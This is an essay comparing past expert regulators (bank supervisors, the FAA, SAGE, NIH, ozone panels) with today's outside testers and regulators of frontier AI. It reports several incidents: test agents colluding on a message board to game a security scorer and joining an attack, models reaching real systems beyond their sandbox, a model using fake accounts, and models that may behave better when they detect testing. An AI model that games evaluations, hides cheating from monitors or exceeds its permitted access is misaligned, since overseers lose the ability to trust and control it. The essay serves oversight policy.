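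After Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) collapsed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve, its main federal supervisor, reviewed its own conduct. The review's *Executive Summary* counts 31 unresolved supervisory findings at SVB, about three times as many as at similar banks. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners noticed weaknesses in how SVB handled interest-rate risk, but they did not issue a formal finding until November 2022. They rated its management satisfactory every year from 2017 to 2021. When an examination in November 2021 found six basic faults in SVB's preparations for withdrawals, staff wondered whether they could reasonably change a rating they had given in July.

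Supervisors then spent more than seven months drafting an agreement that would make the bank fix its management, and the bank failed before they delivered it. On March 9, customers withdrew over $40 billion. Managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day, for a total of about 85% of deposits. By comparison, Washington Mutual lost $19 billion over 16 days in 2008.

Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, and the rules gave it a long transition before stricter standards applied. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* also blames a change of policy after Congress loosened banking law in 2018. The Fed had asked its supervisors to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher burden of proof, and some became reluctant to escalate problems. *Key Takeaways* concedes that tougher rules might not have saved the bank.

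When Silicon Valley Bank failed its internal tests of whether it could survive heavy withdrawals, its managers switched to less cautious assumptions. An AI developer that designs its own safety tests could also loosen them after a failure, and a supervisor who checked only the final result might not notice.

### Relying on the company

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilot. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Boeing had added MCAS because the new model's larger engines changed how the plane handled.

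Much of what the FAA knew about MCAS came from Boeing. The FAA lets some of a manufacturer's employees do certification work for the agency. By 2016 the FAA had delegated 87% of this work to Boeing, including the plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Insurance Journal (2020) reports that Boeing officials mentioned MCAS at meetings with the FAA in 2012 and 2013 but did not emphasise it.

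Some of this was deliberate. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) quotes Boeing minutes from June 2013, which say that "there may be a greater certification and training impact" if the company emphasised MCAS as a new function. Boeing's staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, and a Boeing employee authorised to represent the FAA agreed.

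A year earlier, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. Four of the authorised employees knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more control over the plane at low speeds. Hours later the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

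Better-informed officials might still have been overruled. The committee found that FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against their own technical experts, as they did over the 787's lightning protection. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who answered said they had perceived "undue pressure".

Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, but government auditors support much of it. The Department of Transportation OIG (2021), the department's internal watchdog, found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that Boeing and the FAA followed the established certification process, so following it more strictly would not have prevented the crashes.

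The FAA was slow even after the first crash. In November 2018 it issued an emergency directive to pilots that didn't mention MCAS by name. In December its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The planes kept flying while Boeing worked on the software. The FAA grounded them on March 13, 2019, three days after the second crash and after China, the European Union and Canada had done so. Passengers were safer for a few days in countries whose regulators acted before the FAA, which is a point in favour of having several regulators.

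Reform has been slow too. Senate Commerce Committee investigators found that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests when the agency was deciding whether the plane could fly again. The Department of Transportation OIG titled its 2024 audit *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues Are Not Effective*.

The FAA has since tried a more promising method. From September 2025, it and Boeing alternated weeks certifying that finished planes were safe to fly. The FAA (2026) found comparable quality in both sets of weeks over eight months, and in July it returned all of this work to Boeing. This comparison is better evidence than a company's promise. But Boeing's inspectors knew the FAA would compare the results, and they were checking how well workers had built each plane, whereas the fault in MCAS was in the design.

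Of the six cases, this is probably the most similar to frontier AI. Developers know their models much better than any official does, and they can change a model after testing. The staff who test models for safety may feel the same pressure as Boeing's authorised employees. But while a crashed airliner leaves wreckage and a flight recorder, an AI system that misbehaves inside a company may leave only records that the company controls.

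### Scientists and ministers

Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, or SAGE, brings scientists together to advise ministers in a crisis, but it had no power to give orders. It first met about Covid-19 in January 2020. The government imposed a national lockdown on March 23.

In *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, Hallett, the chair of the public inquiry into the pandemic, calls February 2020 "a lost month". In November 2025 she published an estimate that locking down one week earlier would have reduced first-wave deaths in England, up to July 1, by 48%, or about 23,000.

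A week mattered so much because infections multiply. A week's delay multiplies them by 2^(7/5), or about 2.6, if they double every five days, and by 2^(7/3), or about 5, if they double every three. SAGE's modellers at first assumed a doubling time of five or six days, when the true figure was nearer three. The inquiry's estimate is smaller than this arithmetic suggests, probably in part because many people had begun to stay at home before the lockdown. That estimate comes from a model and can't be tested directly.

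The wrong doubling time was the scientists' error, though a shortage of tests made it hard to avoid. According to SAGE's minutes for March 13, its members believed that Britain probably had more cases than they had thought, and they agreed unanimously that completely suppressing the virus would cause a second peak later. A second wave did come, but they had undervalued the time that suppression could allow for developing treatments and vaccines. Two House of Commons committees concluded in 2021 that early policy had followed the official scientific advice, and that advisers and ministers had shared a kind of groupthink.

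The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* is more favourable to the scientists, praising SAGE for high-quality advice "at extreme pace". It still recommends that the government recruit SAGE's experts openly and give Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland a place in the group, changes that might have brought in someone who disagreed about the second peak.

Ministers' errors are clearest later in 2020, when scientists knew much more. The UK government lifted most restrictions in England on July 4 despite advice that this was high-risk. In September, SAGE recommended a short "circuit breaker" lockdown. Ministers chose weaker measures, and England needed a second national lockdown in November. Welsh ministers received advice on October 5 that they needed further restrictions, but waited until October 23 to introduce a two-week lockdown. In Northern Ireland, ministers chose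 four weeks of restrictions after hearing that they needed six, then let them lapse for a week in the middle. Scotland quickly imposed strict local measures and avoided a national lockdown that autumn. All four governments had scientific advice, so politics probably explains much of the difference between their responses.

Ministers also failed to give SAGE clear objectives, such as how many lost school days they would accept to prevent a death. When ministers said they were "following the science", they gave the false impression, in Hallett's view, that SAGE was making the decisions. Some of the scientists received threats as a result.

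The experts at Britain's medicines regulator did much better in 2020. That December, Britain became the first country to approve a Covid vaccine and begin a vaccination programme. The regulator had examined the trial data as they arrived instead of waiting for the complete file, and it had the legal power to approve the vaccine.

Government AI testers in Britain and the United States are in the same position as SAGE, Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies. Ministers who ask the testers only whether a model is "safe" will repeat the mistake made with SAGE in 2020.

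### Rules that moved with the evidence

American biologists adopted rules for genetic engineering before it was known to have hurt anyone. In the early 1970s they learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and he put the experiment off. In 1974 he and ten others asked scientists everywhere to pause the riskiest work, and nearly everyone complied. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to agree on how to resume.

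The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of America's medical research, had set up a committee to write detailed rules. NIH published them in June 1976. The rules banned some experiments and sorted the rest into four levels of laboratory security. For riskier work, biologists also had to use weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory.

Researchers then tested whether the fears were justified. Infectious disease specialists met in 1977 and judged that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to start an epidemic. At NIH, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and exposed mice to them. The mice rarely became infected, so the virus's DNA was much less dangerous in the bacteria than in the virus itself. NIH relaxed its rules in 1979 and several more times in the early 1980s, until most experiments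 no longer needed its approval.

The caution made some research harder. In 1978 a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert had to take its work on human insulin to Porton Down, a British military research site, to find a secure enough laboratory. A rival team working with the young company Genentech had just succeeded with synthetic DNA, which the rules did not cover.

NIH could enforce the rules by withdrawing research money. It did so after Martin Cline, a doctor in Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without approval. NIH had no such power over private companies, although many promised to comply. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard, didn't trust the arrangement and asked a board of eight residents, none of whom worked on recombinant DNA, to review it. After months of hearings, the board recommended allowing the research with a few extra safeguards,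 which was close to what the experts had decided.

Nobody knows how much harm the committee prevented, because the danger turned out to be much smaller than Berg's colleagues had feared. Most biologists also wanted looser rules, so the episode doesn't show that they would have tightened them as readily.

Experts on the ozone layer helped to tighten rules. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs, chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol. It required them only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, but also to review the rules at least every four years with the help of expert panels. If members could not agree unanimously on faster cuts,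 a two-thirds majority could impose those cuts on everyone without a new treaty.

The Montreal Protocol has three expert panels, which assess the state of the ozone layer, the effects of its depletion on health and the environment, and the available substitutes for the chemicals that damage it. Many members of the panel on substitutes worked for companies that made or used the chemicals. Edward Parson argued in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) that this was a strength, because engineers from different firms solved technical problems together and could tell which of industry's objections were real. In 1989 the experts reported that industry could replace nearly all CFCs by 2000. Governments agreed the next year to end production by then, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for rich countries up to 1996.

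Industry's involvement did not always help. Farmers who used methyl bromide, a pesticide that destroys ozone, won exemptions for years after the 2005 deadline for rich countries to stop using it.

The controls on ozone-depleting chemicals have still achieved a lot. Paul Newman and colleagues estimated in 2009 that, without them, two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065. Scientists now expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040. Scientists can also detect violations. In 2018, researchers found from air samples that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

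Frontier AI resembles CFCs in having only a few large producers, which makes an agreement easier to negotiate. But chemical companies could sell a substitute for CFCs, while a developer that gives up a dangerous model may have nothing to sell in its place. The risk from AI also can't be measured as directly as CFCs in an air sample. The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after the first warning about CFCs, and a similar delay may be too long for AI, since the most advanced systems in 2013 could barely write a sentence.

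### The disasters that didn't happen

Most of this evidence comes from inquiries held after disasters, which are good at explaining how regulators fail but can't establish how often they do. Suppose one regulator catches 99 of every 100 dangerous products and another catches 50. An inquiry into a product that either one missed will probably find much the same thing, that somebody saw a warning sign and didn't act.

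Investigators also know afterwards which warnings mattered. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) acknowledges that its reviewers wrote with the benefit of hindsight. How strongly Silicon Valley Bank's 31 unresolved findings warned of its failure depends on how many banks with a similar number survived.

The FAA's safety record looks far better over a longer period. According to agency figures cited by the Senate Commerce Committee, deaths per 100 million passengers on American commercial flights fell by 95% in the 20 years before 2018. Airlines, pilots and manufacturers deserve part of the credit, and the regulator's share is difficult to determine.

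People usually notice that a harm was prevented only if someone else failed to prevent it. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve the sedative thalidomide until she saw better evidence of its safety. She became famous because other countries had allowed the drug, and about 10,000 babies there were born with severe defects. The harm from excessive caution is even harder to see, because patients who die waiting for a good drug seldom know that a regulator delayed it.

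Some researchers have studied large numbers of regulatory decisions to get around these problems. The best evidence on speed comes from drug approvals. The FDA has target dates for its decisions, and Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs it approved in the last two months before a deadline were several times as likely to leave the market for safety reasons. FDA staff disputed the data, and Carpenter's team replied that the pattern held after corrections. Nicholas Downing and colleagues reported in 2017 that 32% of 222 new drugs had a safety problem after approval, such as a serious new warning. Problems were more common among drugs the FDA approved close to its deadline and less common among those it reviewed in under 200 days, perhaps because the faster reviews were easier cases.

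Those results suggest that the danger comes from rushing a hard decision at the last minute. That is a problem for Karen Kornbluh's proposal to give an AI agency firm deadlines. But deadlines can still do more good than harm. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster drug reviews had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that later proved unsafe had caused the loss of at most about 56,000.

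The clearest evidence that regulators can prevent harm comes from randomized inspections. California's workplace safety agency selected some firms for inspection at random, which let David Levine and colleagues compare them with similar firms that were not selected. In 2012 they reported that inspections had reduced injuries by 9.4%, with no detectable loss of jobs.

Two natural experiments shed light on the effects of bank supervision. Beverly Hirtle and colleagues found in 2020 that banks which got more attention from the Federal Reserve, because they were among the largest in their district, held safer loans than similar banks elsewhere and were no less profitable. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues studied banks that federal and state supervisors took turns examining on a fixed schedule, and found that federal examiners downgraded them almost twice as often as state examiners did. So the Fed's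 supervision may do some good on average, even though it failed with SVB.

All these studies depend on hundreds of comparable drugs, factories or banks. They show that expert regulators can reduce ordinary harm, and that the pace and independence of a review can affect the outcome. They contain very little evidence on catastrophes that happen once in a generation or a technology that changes substantially every few months.

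### Power, information and the burden of proof

| Expert body | What it knew | How fast it acted | Its power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NISA | A tsunami could cut the plant's power | No specific order in five years | Could license and inspect, but relied on persuasion for old plants | Three meltdowns |
| FAA | Little about the redesigned MCAS before the first crash | Grounded the plane four and a half months after that crash | Could refuse a certificate or ground a plane | 346 deaths |
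| Federal Reserve | Many of SVB's weaknesses, but it underrated the worst | Spent seven months on an agreement it never delivered | Could order a bank to change | The bank collapsed in two days |
| SAGE | Too little at first, much more by the summer | Gave advice at great speed | Could only advise | Late lockdowns |
| NIH committee | Little at first, then laboratory evidence | Rules in 16 months, relaxed from 1979 | Advised NIH, which controlled research money | No known epidemic |
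| Montreal panels | Good measurements of ozone and substitutes | Reviews at least every four years | Could only advise | Ozone layer recovering |

Formal power did not predict success in these six cases. The FAA and the Federal Reserve could have stopped the companies they supervised but didn't, while the Montreal panels succeeded without the power to stop anyone. Six hand-picked cases don't justify leaving an AI regulator without powers. The panels succeeded because governments had promised in advance to review the rules and had an easy way to change them. Ministers had made no such promise to SAGE. A law could require a minister who receives a serious warning about an AI model to act on it within days or explain in public why not.

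A regulator also needs information that doesn't pass through the company. Atmospheric scientists could measure CFCs without asking a chemical firm, whereas the FAA learned about the MCAS flight-control software from employees whose careers depended on Boeing. An AI regulator would need direct access to models, including the versions developers use internally, and notice of any change large enough to make earlier test results unreliable. But a regulator with enough information can still act too late. The Federal Reserve knew plenty about Silicon Valley Bank, and its supervisors kept collecting more information when they should have acted.

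SVB's supervisors had no rule that put the burden of proof on the bank. They had to build a case before they could lower its rating, and SVB could keep operating as it was in the meantime. The NIH committee began with strict rules and relaxed them once scientists had evidence that an experiment was safe. Starting with strict rules has a large advantage in fast-moving cases, because the public stays protected while the experts decide. It also gives the people who want to go ahead a reason to produce the evidence.

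This may be harder to do for AI. Rowe and Martin could test the feared danger on mice in a sealed laboratory, but the attack on Hugging Face began inside a test that was supposed to contain OpenAI's agents. The biologists also worked for years with much the same strain of *E. coli*, so evidence that it was safe remained valid. An AI developer may replace its model within months, and the regulator would then need to gather much of the evidence again.

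## How have AI's own expert overseers done so far?

Governments began setting up specialist bodies to test frontier AI only in 2023, so the record is short. The testers have learned a great deal, mostly because companies chose to give them access, but very little of what they found obliged anyone to act. The European Commission gained the power to order a developer to take a model off the market only four months ago.

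### Britain's tests and how long they last

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models from companies that agree to give it access. Its job is to inform governments. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years.

The institute's best-known tests use cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model tries to take over without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended range from start to finish. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks. On December 1, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that these two newer OpenAI models had taken over the institute's hardest network in every run they completed. The institute had hardened this network and had not planted a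 way in. Both models did original security research, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

Real networks are harder targets than AISI's ranges, which the institute has acknowledged have no active defenders, defensive software or penalty for setting off an alarm. In the December test, the institute also ran the models with their safeguards switched off, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start.

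Even so, models went from beating the institute's first range to beating its last in under eight months, faster than its own forecasts had led it to expect. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat that trend too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Task length grows 2.8-fold in a year at the slower rate and 5.9-fold at the faster one. A new range with tasks eight times as long as any current model can manage, which is three doublings away, should therefore last two years at the slower rate but only 14 months at the faster one, and building it will take up some of that time.

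The hardest range also gave little warning. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded on it, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time it finished. A test is most informative while models pass it only sometimes, and this one seems to have skipped that stage. It also can't rank the models that beat it. Some failures may only mean that the tester allowed too little computing power, because the institute has found that models look more capable when it lets them use more.

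The models are also becoming harder to test. In July AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In April it had put an AI agent in a closed test environment, and despite the institute's precautions the agent worked out which organisation was running the test and inferred who one of the operators was. A model that can identify who is testing it may behave better during the test than it otherwise would.

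AISI can't block a release. It said its December results supported the "Critical" rating for cyber risk that OpenAI had already given both models, and by then both were on sale. The public gets them with safeguards, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI should have held them back. But in February AISI had published an automated method for getting past the safeguards of the best-defended systems, and nobody outside OpenAI had the job of deciding whether its safeguards were good enough.

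A finding can give defenders some time. AISI shares its work with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which helps organisations protect their networks. In July, AISI estimated that the best models anyone can download were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. It cautioned that this gap might not hold for the latest jumps in ability. If it does, defenders have roughly half a year after each result before criminals can run something similar on their own machines.

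### An American tester with three names

The Biden administration set up the American counterpart in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the Commerce Department's standards agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The latest name adopts President Trump's preferred term for AI, "Super Intelligence." Kornbluh reports that Trump has threatened to have the Securities and Exchange Commission make the term mandatory.

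Lutnick's changes to the centre's remit matter more than the new names. He kept its job of testing models for threats to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, under voluntary agreements with the companies. He also asked it to oppose foreign regulation that would burden American technology. Japan's nuclear regulator had a similar conflict of interest because it was part of a ministry that promoted nuclear power.

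The centre did publish useful work. It and its British counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published the results in November and December 2024. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models at cyber tasks. This result suited the administration, but the British institute's involvement is a reason to trust it.

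Outsiders can't judge the centre well now that it has stopped publishing. Its staff may be finding serious problems quickly and telling the right people, but the centre has no way of showing this without published results, permanent leadership or protection from the White House.

The Commerce Department also used export controls to force Anthropic's models off public access in June, so the same cabinet secretary oversees both the testers and the power to stop a model. But politicians hold that power, and they can use it without a finding from the testers or choose not to use it when the testers find something.

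### What METR could confirm about Anthropic

METR, a non-profit research organisation in California, has carried out some of the closest outside scrutiny of AI companies. It measures what AI models can do and whether people can control them. It has no legal authority and depends on companies to invite it in.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. METR gave its opinion in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the models it had in July, but they based this mainly on those models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"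 and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also concluded, from examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, that its monitoring was probably weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reason for their agreement matters a lot, because it has an expiry date. Put roughly,

risk = (chance that a model tries to cause a catastrophe) × (chance that it succeeds if it tries)

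If a model would fail 99 times out of 100, the risk is at most 1%, even if nothing is known about its goals. If a later model would succeed half the time, the same reasoning only shows that the risk is at most 50%. Showing that the risk is lower would require good evidence about the model's goals or the safeguards around it, and Jurkovic and colleagues found the available evidence inadequate.

It is also getting harder to establish the limits of what AI models can do. In June, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously tried could solve, and METR could not set an upper limit on its abilities from the tasks alone. Relying also on past trends and limited information from Anthropic, METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate cutting-edge research projects lasting several weeks.

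That trend then became less dependable. In November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Kornbluh summarises as finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was doing more of the work. On the same day, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that July's models had posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the early-warning threshold that Anthropic had set for AI that speeds up AI research. This outside confirmation that a warning was plausible came almost four months later, which is late for an early warning.

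An earlier review had the same weakness. In May METR agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research, but thought Anthropic had not shown this. The company had relied on a small survey of its staff and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed partly because the model had been out for some time and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated a whole field. A regulator deciding whether to allow the release would not have had that evidence.

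### Six days at OpenAI

METR also investigated the attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned there.

About 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on a security test, and about 700 of them joined the attack, most often to learn how the test was scored so they could fool the scoring. Greenblatt adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, though they put effort into hiding their cheating from the automatic scorer. This is important evidence about loss of control, and it's hard to imagine how outsiders could have got it without the agents' records,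 including their private reasoning. OpenAI handed over about 1,300 of these records.

OpenAI also agreed to the investigation's narrow limits. Nearly all the data came from one week, July 7 to 13. OpenAI has since said its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and went on compromising its own systems after July 13. The investigators could not look into either. They also had no remit to judge OpenAI's safeguards, its own inquiry or its planned fixes, and they could not question the main model involved because OpenAI had shut it down.

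The investigators could not read everything in the time they had, so they relied heavily on AI. According to Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, their analysis used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per record. The model that did most of the reading came from the same family as one that had played a minor part in the attack, and in at least one case its summary made an agent's malicious behaviour look more innocent than it was. The investigators noticed this and reported it. Catching agents that were actually covering for each other would require a model from another company to do the reading.

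Twenty-five investigations on this scale would use up CAISSI's whole annual budget in computing costs alone, before it paid a single salary.

METR has disclosed the terms of its work each time, so readers can compare them. For its September test of Mythos 5.1, for example, METR says that it worked unpaid and that Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

| METR's work in 2026 | What it saw | What the company could do to the text |
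|---|---|---|
| August: OpenAI's agents | Six days on site and about 1,300 records | Redact it |
| September: Claude Mythos 5.1 | Ten working days with the model, its scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview | Review and edit it |
| October: misalignment risk at Anthropic | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto or redact it (Anthropic did neither) |
| November: speed of research at Anthropic | A private version of the risk report and extensive internal data | Redact it (Anthropic removed most of the best evidence) |

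Expert overseers' access has clearly improved. Akinai Kanehiro (2026) reported in Japan that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, and that it could not veto their published analysis. But in November Anthropic told METR that it was removing details that could help other developers move faster. That is a decent reason, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would make the race between developers worse. The removal still made METR's right to publish less useful, because readers had to trust its most important findings without seeing the evidence.

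In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR and helped investigate OpenAI's agents, explains why this is a problem. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so she thinks auditors have little to verify yet. She wants outside investigators to publish as much raw evidence as they can, partly so that other scientists can tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one.

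Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people, some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the comparison overstates METR's authority, since a bank can't remove its supervisors. Gyges is right that METR lacks authority, but its record on independence is somewhat better than Gyges allows, because it has repeatedly said in public that Anthropic's evidence wasn't good enough.

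### Europe's new powers

The European Commission can inspect an AI model without an invitation from its developer. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Office has been able to enforce the part of the EU's AI Act that covers general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and restrict the model's sale. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026).

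A scientific panel advises the AI Office. Europe appointed the panel's 60 independent experts in June, according to Stan. The panel can send the office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a serious risk across the EU, and the Commission decides how to respond.

So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, after both disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and entered other people's systems. On December 4 Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly this month. Because the companies themselves disclosed the problem, these cases don't show whether the panel would have spotted it first.

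METR published its findings on OpenAI's agents about six weeks after the week it studied. The Commission was still preparing a formal investigation nearly five months after that week. Some of the delay was unavoidable because the Commission had no enforcement powers until August. It should be able to ask about May, or about the safeguards, without OpenAI's agreement.

Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption excludes tests like these altogether. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, trace the Act's wider problems with agents to assumptions lawmakers made before agents were common. The Act treats an AI system as a fairly stable product with clear boundaries and clearly responsible people. An agent that picks up new tools and acts for weeks doesn't fit that description well. Gardhouse and colleagues also worry that the Act splits enforcement between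 the AI Office and national authorities, relies on codes and standards that industry helps to write, and needs more technical staff than governments have managed to hire. The EU has meanwhile postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and, for some types, August 2028.

### Panels for the whole world

Two international panels do something different. They test nothing, but summarise what other people have found.

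Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after a summit in Britain in 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 100 experts contribute. An interim version appeared in May 2024, and full reports followed in January 2025 and February 2026. The writers set out where researchers agree and disagree, and deliberately don't recommend policies. The report is valuable to the many governments that have no testers of their own and would otherwise have to rely on company announcements. But a yearly report goes out of date quickly when the length of the cyber tasks that models can do grows almost sixfold in a year. Apparently for this reason, the writers began issuing shorter updates between editions in October 2025.

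In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed 40 experts to an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, over the objections of the United States. The panel is to write a yearly summary that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it.

No government has promised to review its rules based on either AI panel's reports, whereas the members of the Montreal Protocol promised to do so based on the ozone panels' reports.

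### Dangers missed and dangers ignored

OpenAI's message boards are the clearest example of a danger that outside experts missed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published on May 19, was a pilot study of the risk that agents might slip out of control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It documented dozens of incidents of misbehaviour, so METR was looking in the right place. But the study covered only a month ending on March 16, so it couldn't catch OpenAI's agents using the boards in training, which started in May. After the attack, METR asked companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, The Decoder reported.

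Anthropic took about seven months to discover one of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records and reported three of the incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how, in August, staff gathering material to share with METR found more records and discovered the fourth incident, which had happened in January. METR had not yet reviewed anything. Anthropic then searched 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious.

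Government experts have made the same kind of mistake. During one of AISI's cyber tests, agents acted against real people and organisations outside the test. The institute disclosed this, tightened its security and said that more work remained. AISI and Anthropic both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested, and that newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they could not agree on whether better training explained the improvement or whether the newer models had noticed that they were being tested. METR had raised a similar doubt about an earlier model in its March review. If the best-informed testers can't tell whether a model behaves well or only appears to during tests, a licensing decision that depends on the difference would be close to a guess.

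In other cases experts found the danger, but no one was required to respond. AISI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. METR twice told Anthropic that the company's evidence of safety was inadequate. Companies have sometimes acted voluntarily. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training after this year's incidents.

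A duty to respond would help with those findings, but it would have done nothing about the message boards or the January break-in, because no outsider knew about them. Discovering such incidents requires someone independent inside the company all year, with the right to read its records. A veto over releases, the power these bodies most obviously lack, would not have helped either, because all of the break-ins happened during tests, and a regulator that licensed models would have to run many more tests.

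## What happens when randomly chosen citizens decide?

A regulator with staff inside a developer all year would find more of these incidents, but somebody would still have to decide how much danger is worth accepting. Supporters of citizens' assemblies want ordinary people, chosen by lot, to make that decision after several days of study and discussion. Governments have held assemblies on abortion, climate policy and nuclear power, and a few governments and companies have tried something similar for AI.

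### From the lottery to the vote

An assembly involves far fewer people than an election, so its organisers can spend much more on each participant. *Reimagining Democracy for AI* gives a range of 40 to 800 members, who often work on the issue for 40 hours or more. Good organisers pay members and help with childcare, because otherwise only people with spare time would come.

A Swiss assembly on AI in 2025 was at the small end of that range. The Federal Statistical Office gave the organisers 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland, balanced by age and sex. Forty people took part and made 20 proposals, mostly about privacy, transparency and human control, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*.

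Most assemblies follow roughly the same steps, and at every step somebody who isn't a member can influence the result.

| Step | What happens | Who can influence the result |
|---|---|---|
| Question | A government or company decides what members will discuss | The sponsor, who can leave out options it dislikes |
| Selection | Organisers invite people at random, then draw members from the volunteers to match the population in age, sex and so on | Organisers, who choose which traits to match |
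| Briefing | Members read a summary of the facts | The experts who write it |
| Witnesses | Specialists and interest groups speak and answer questions | Whoever picks the witnesses |
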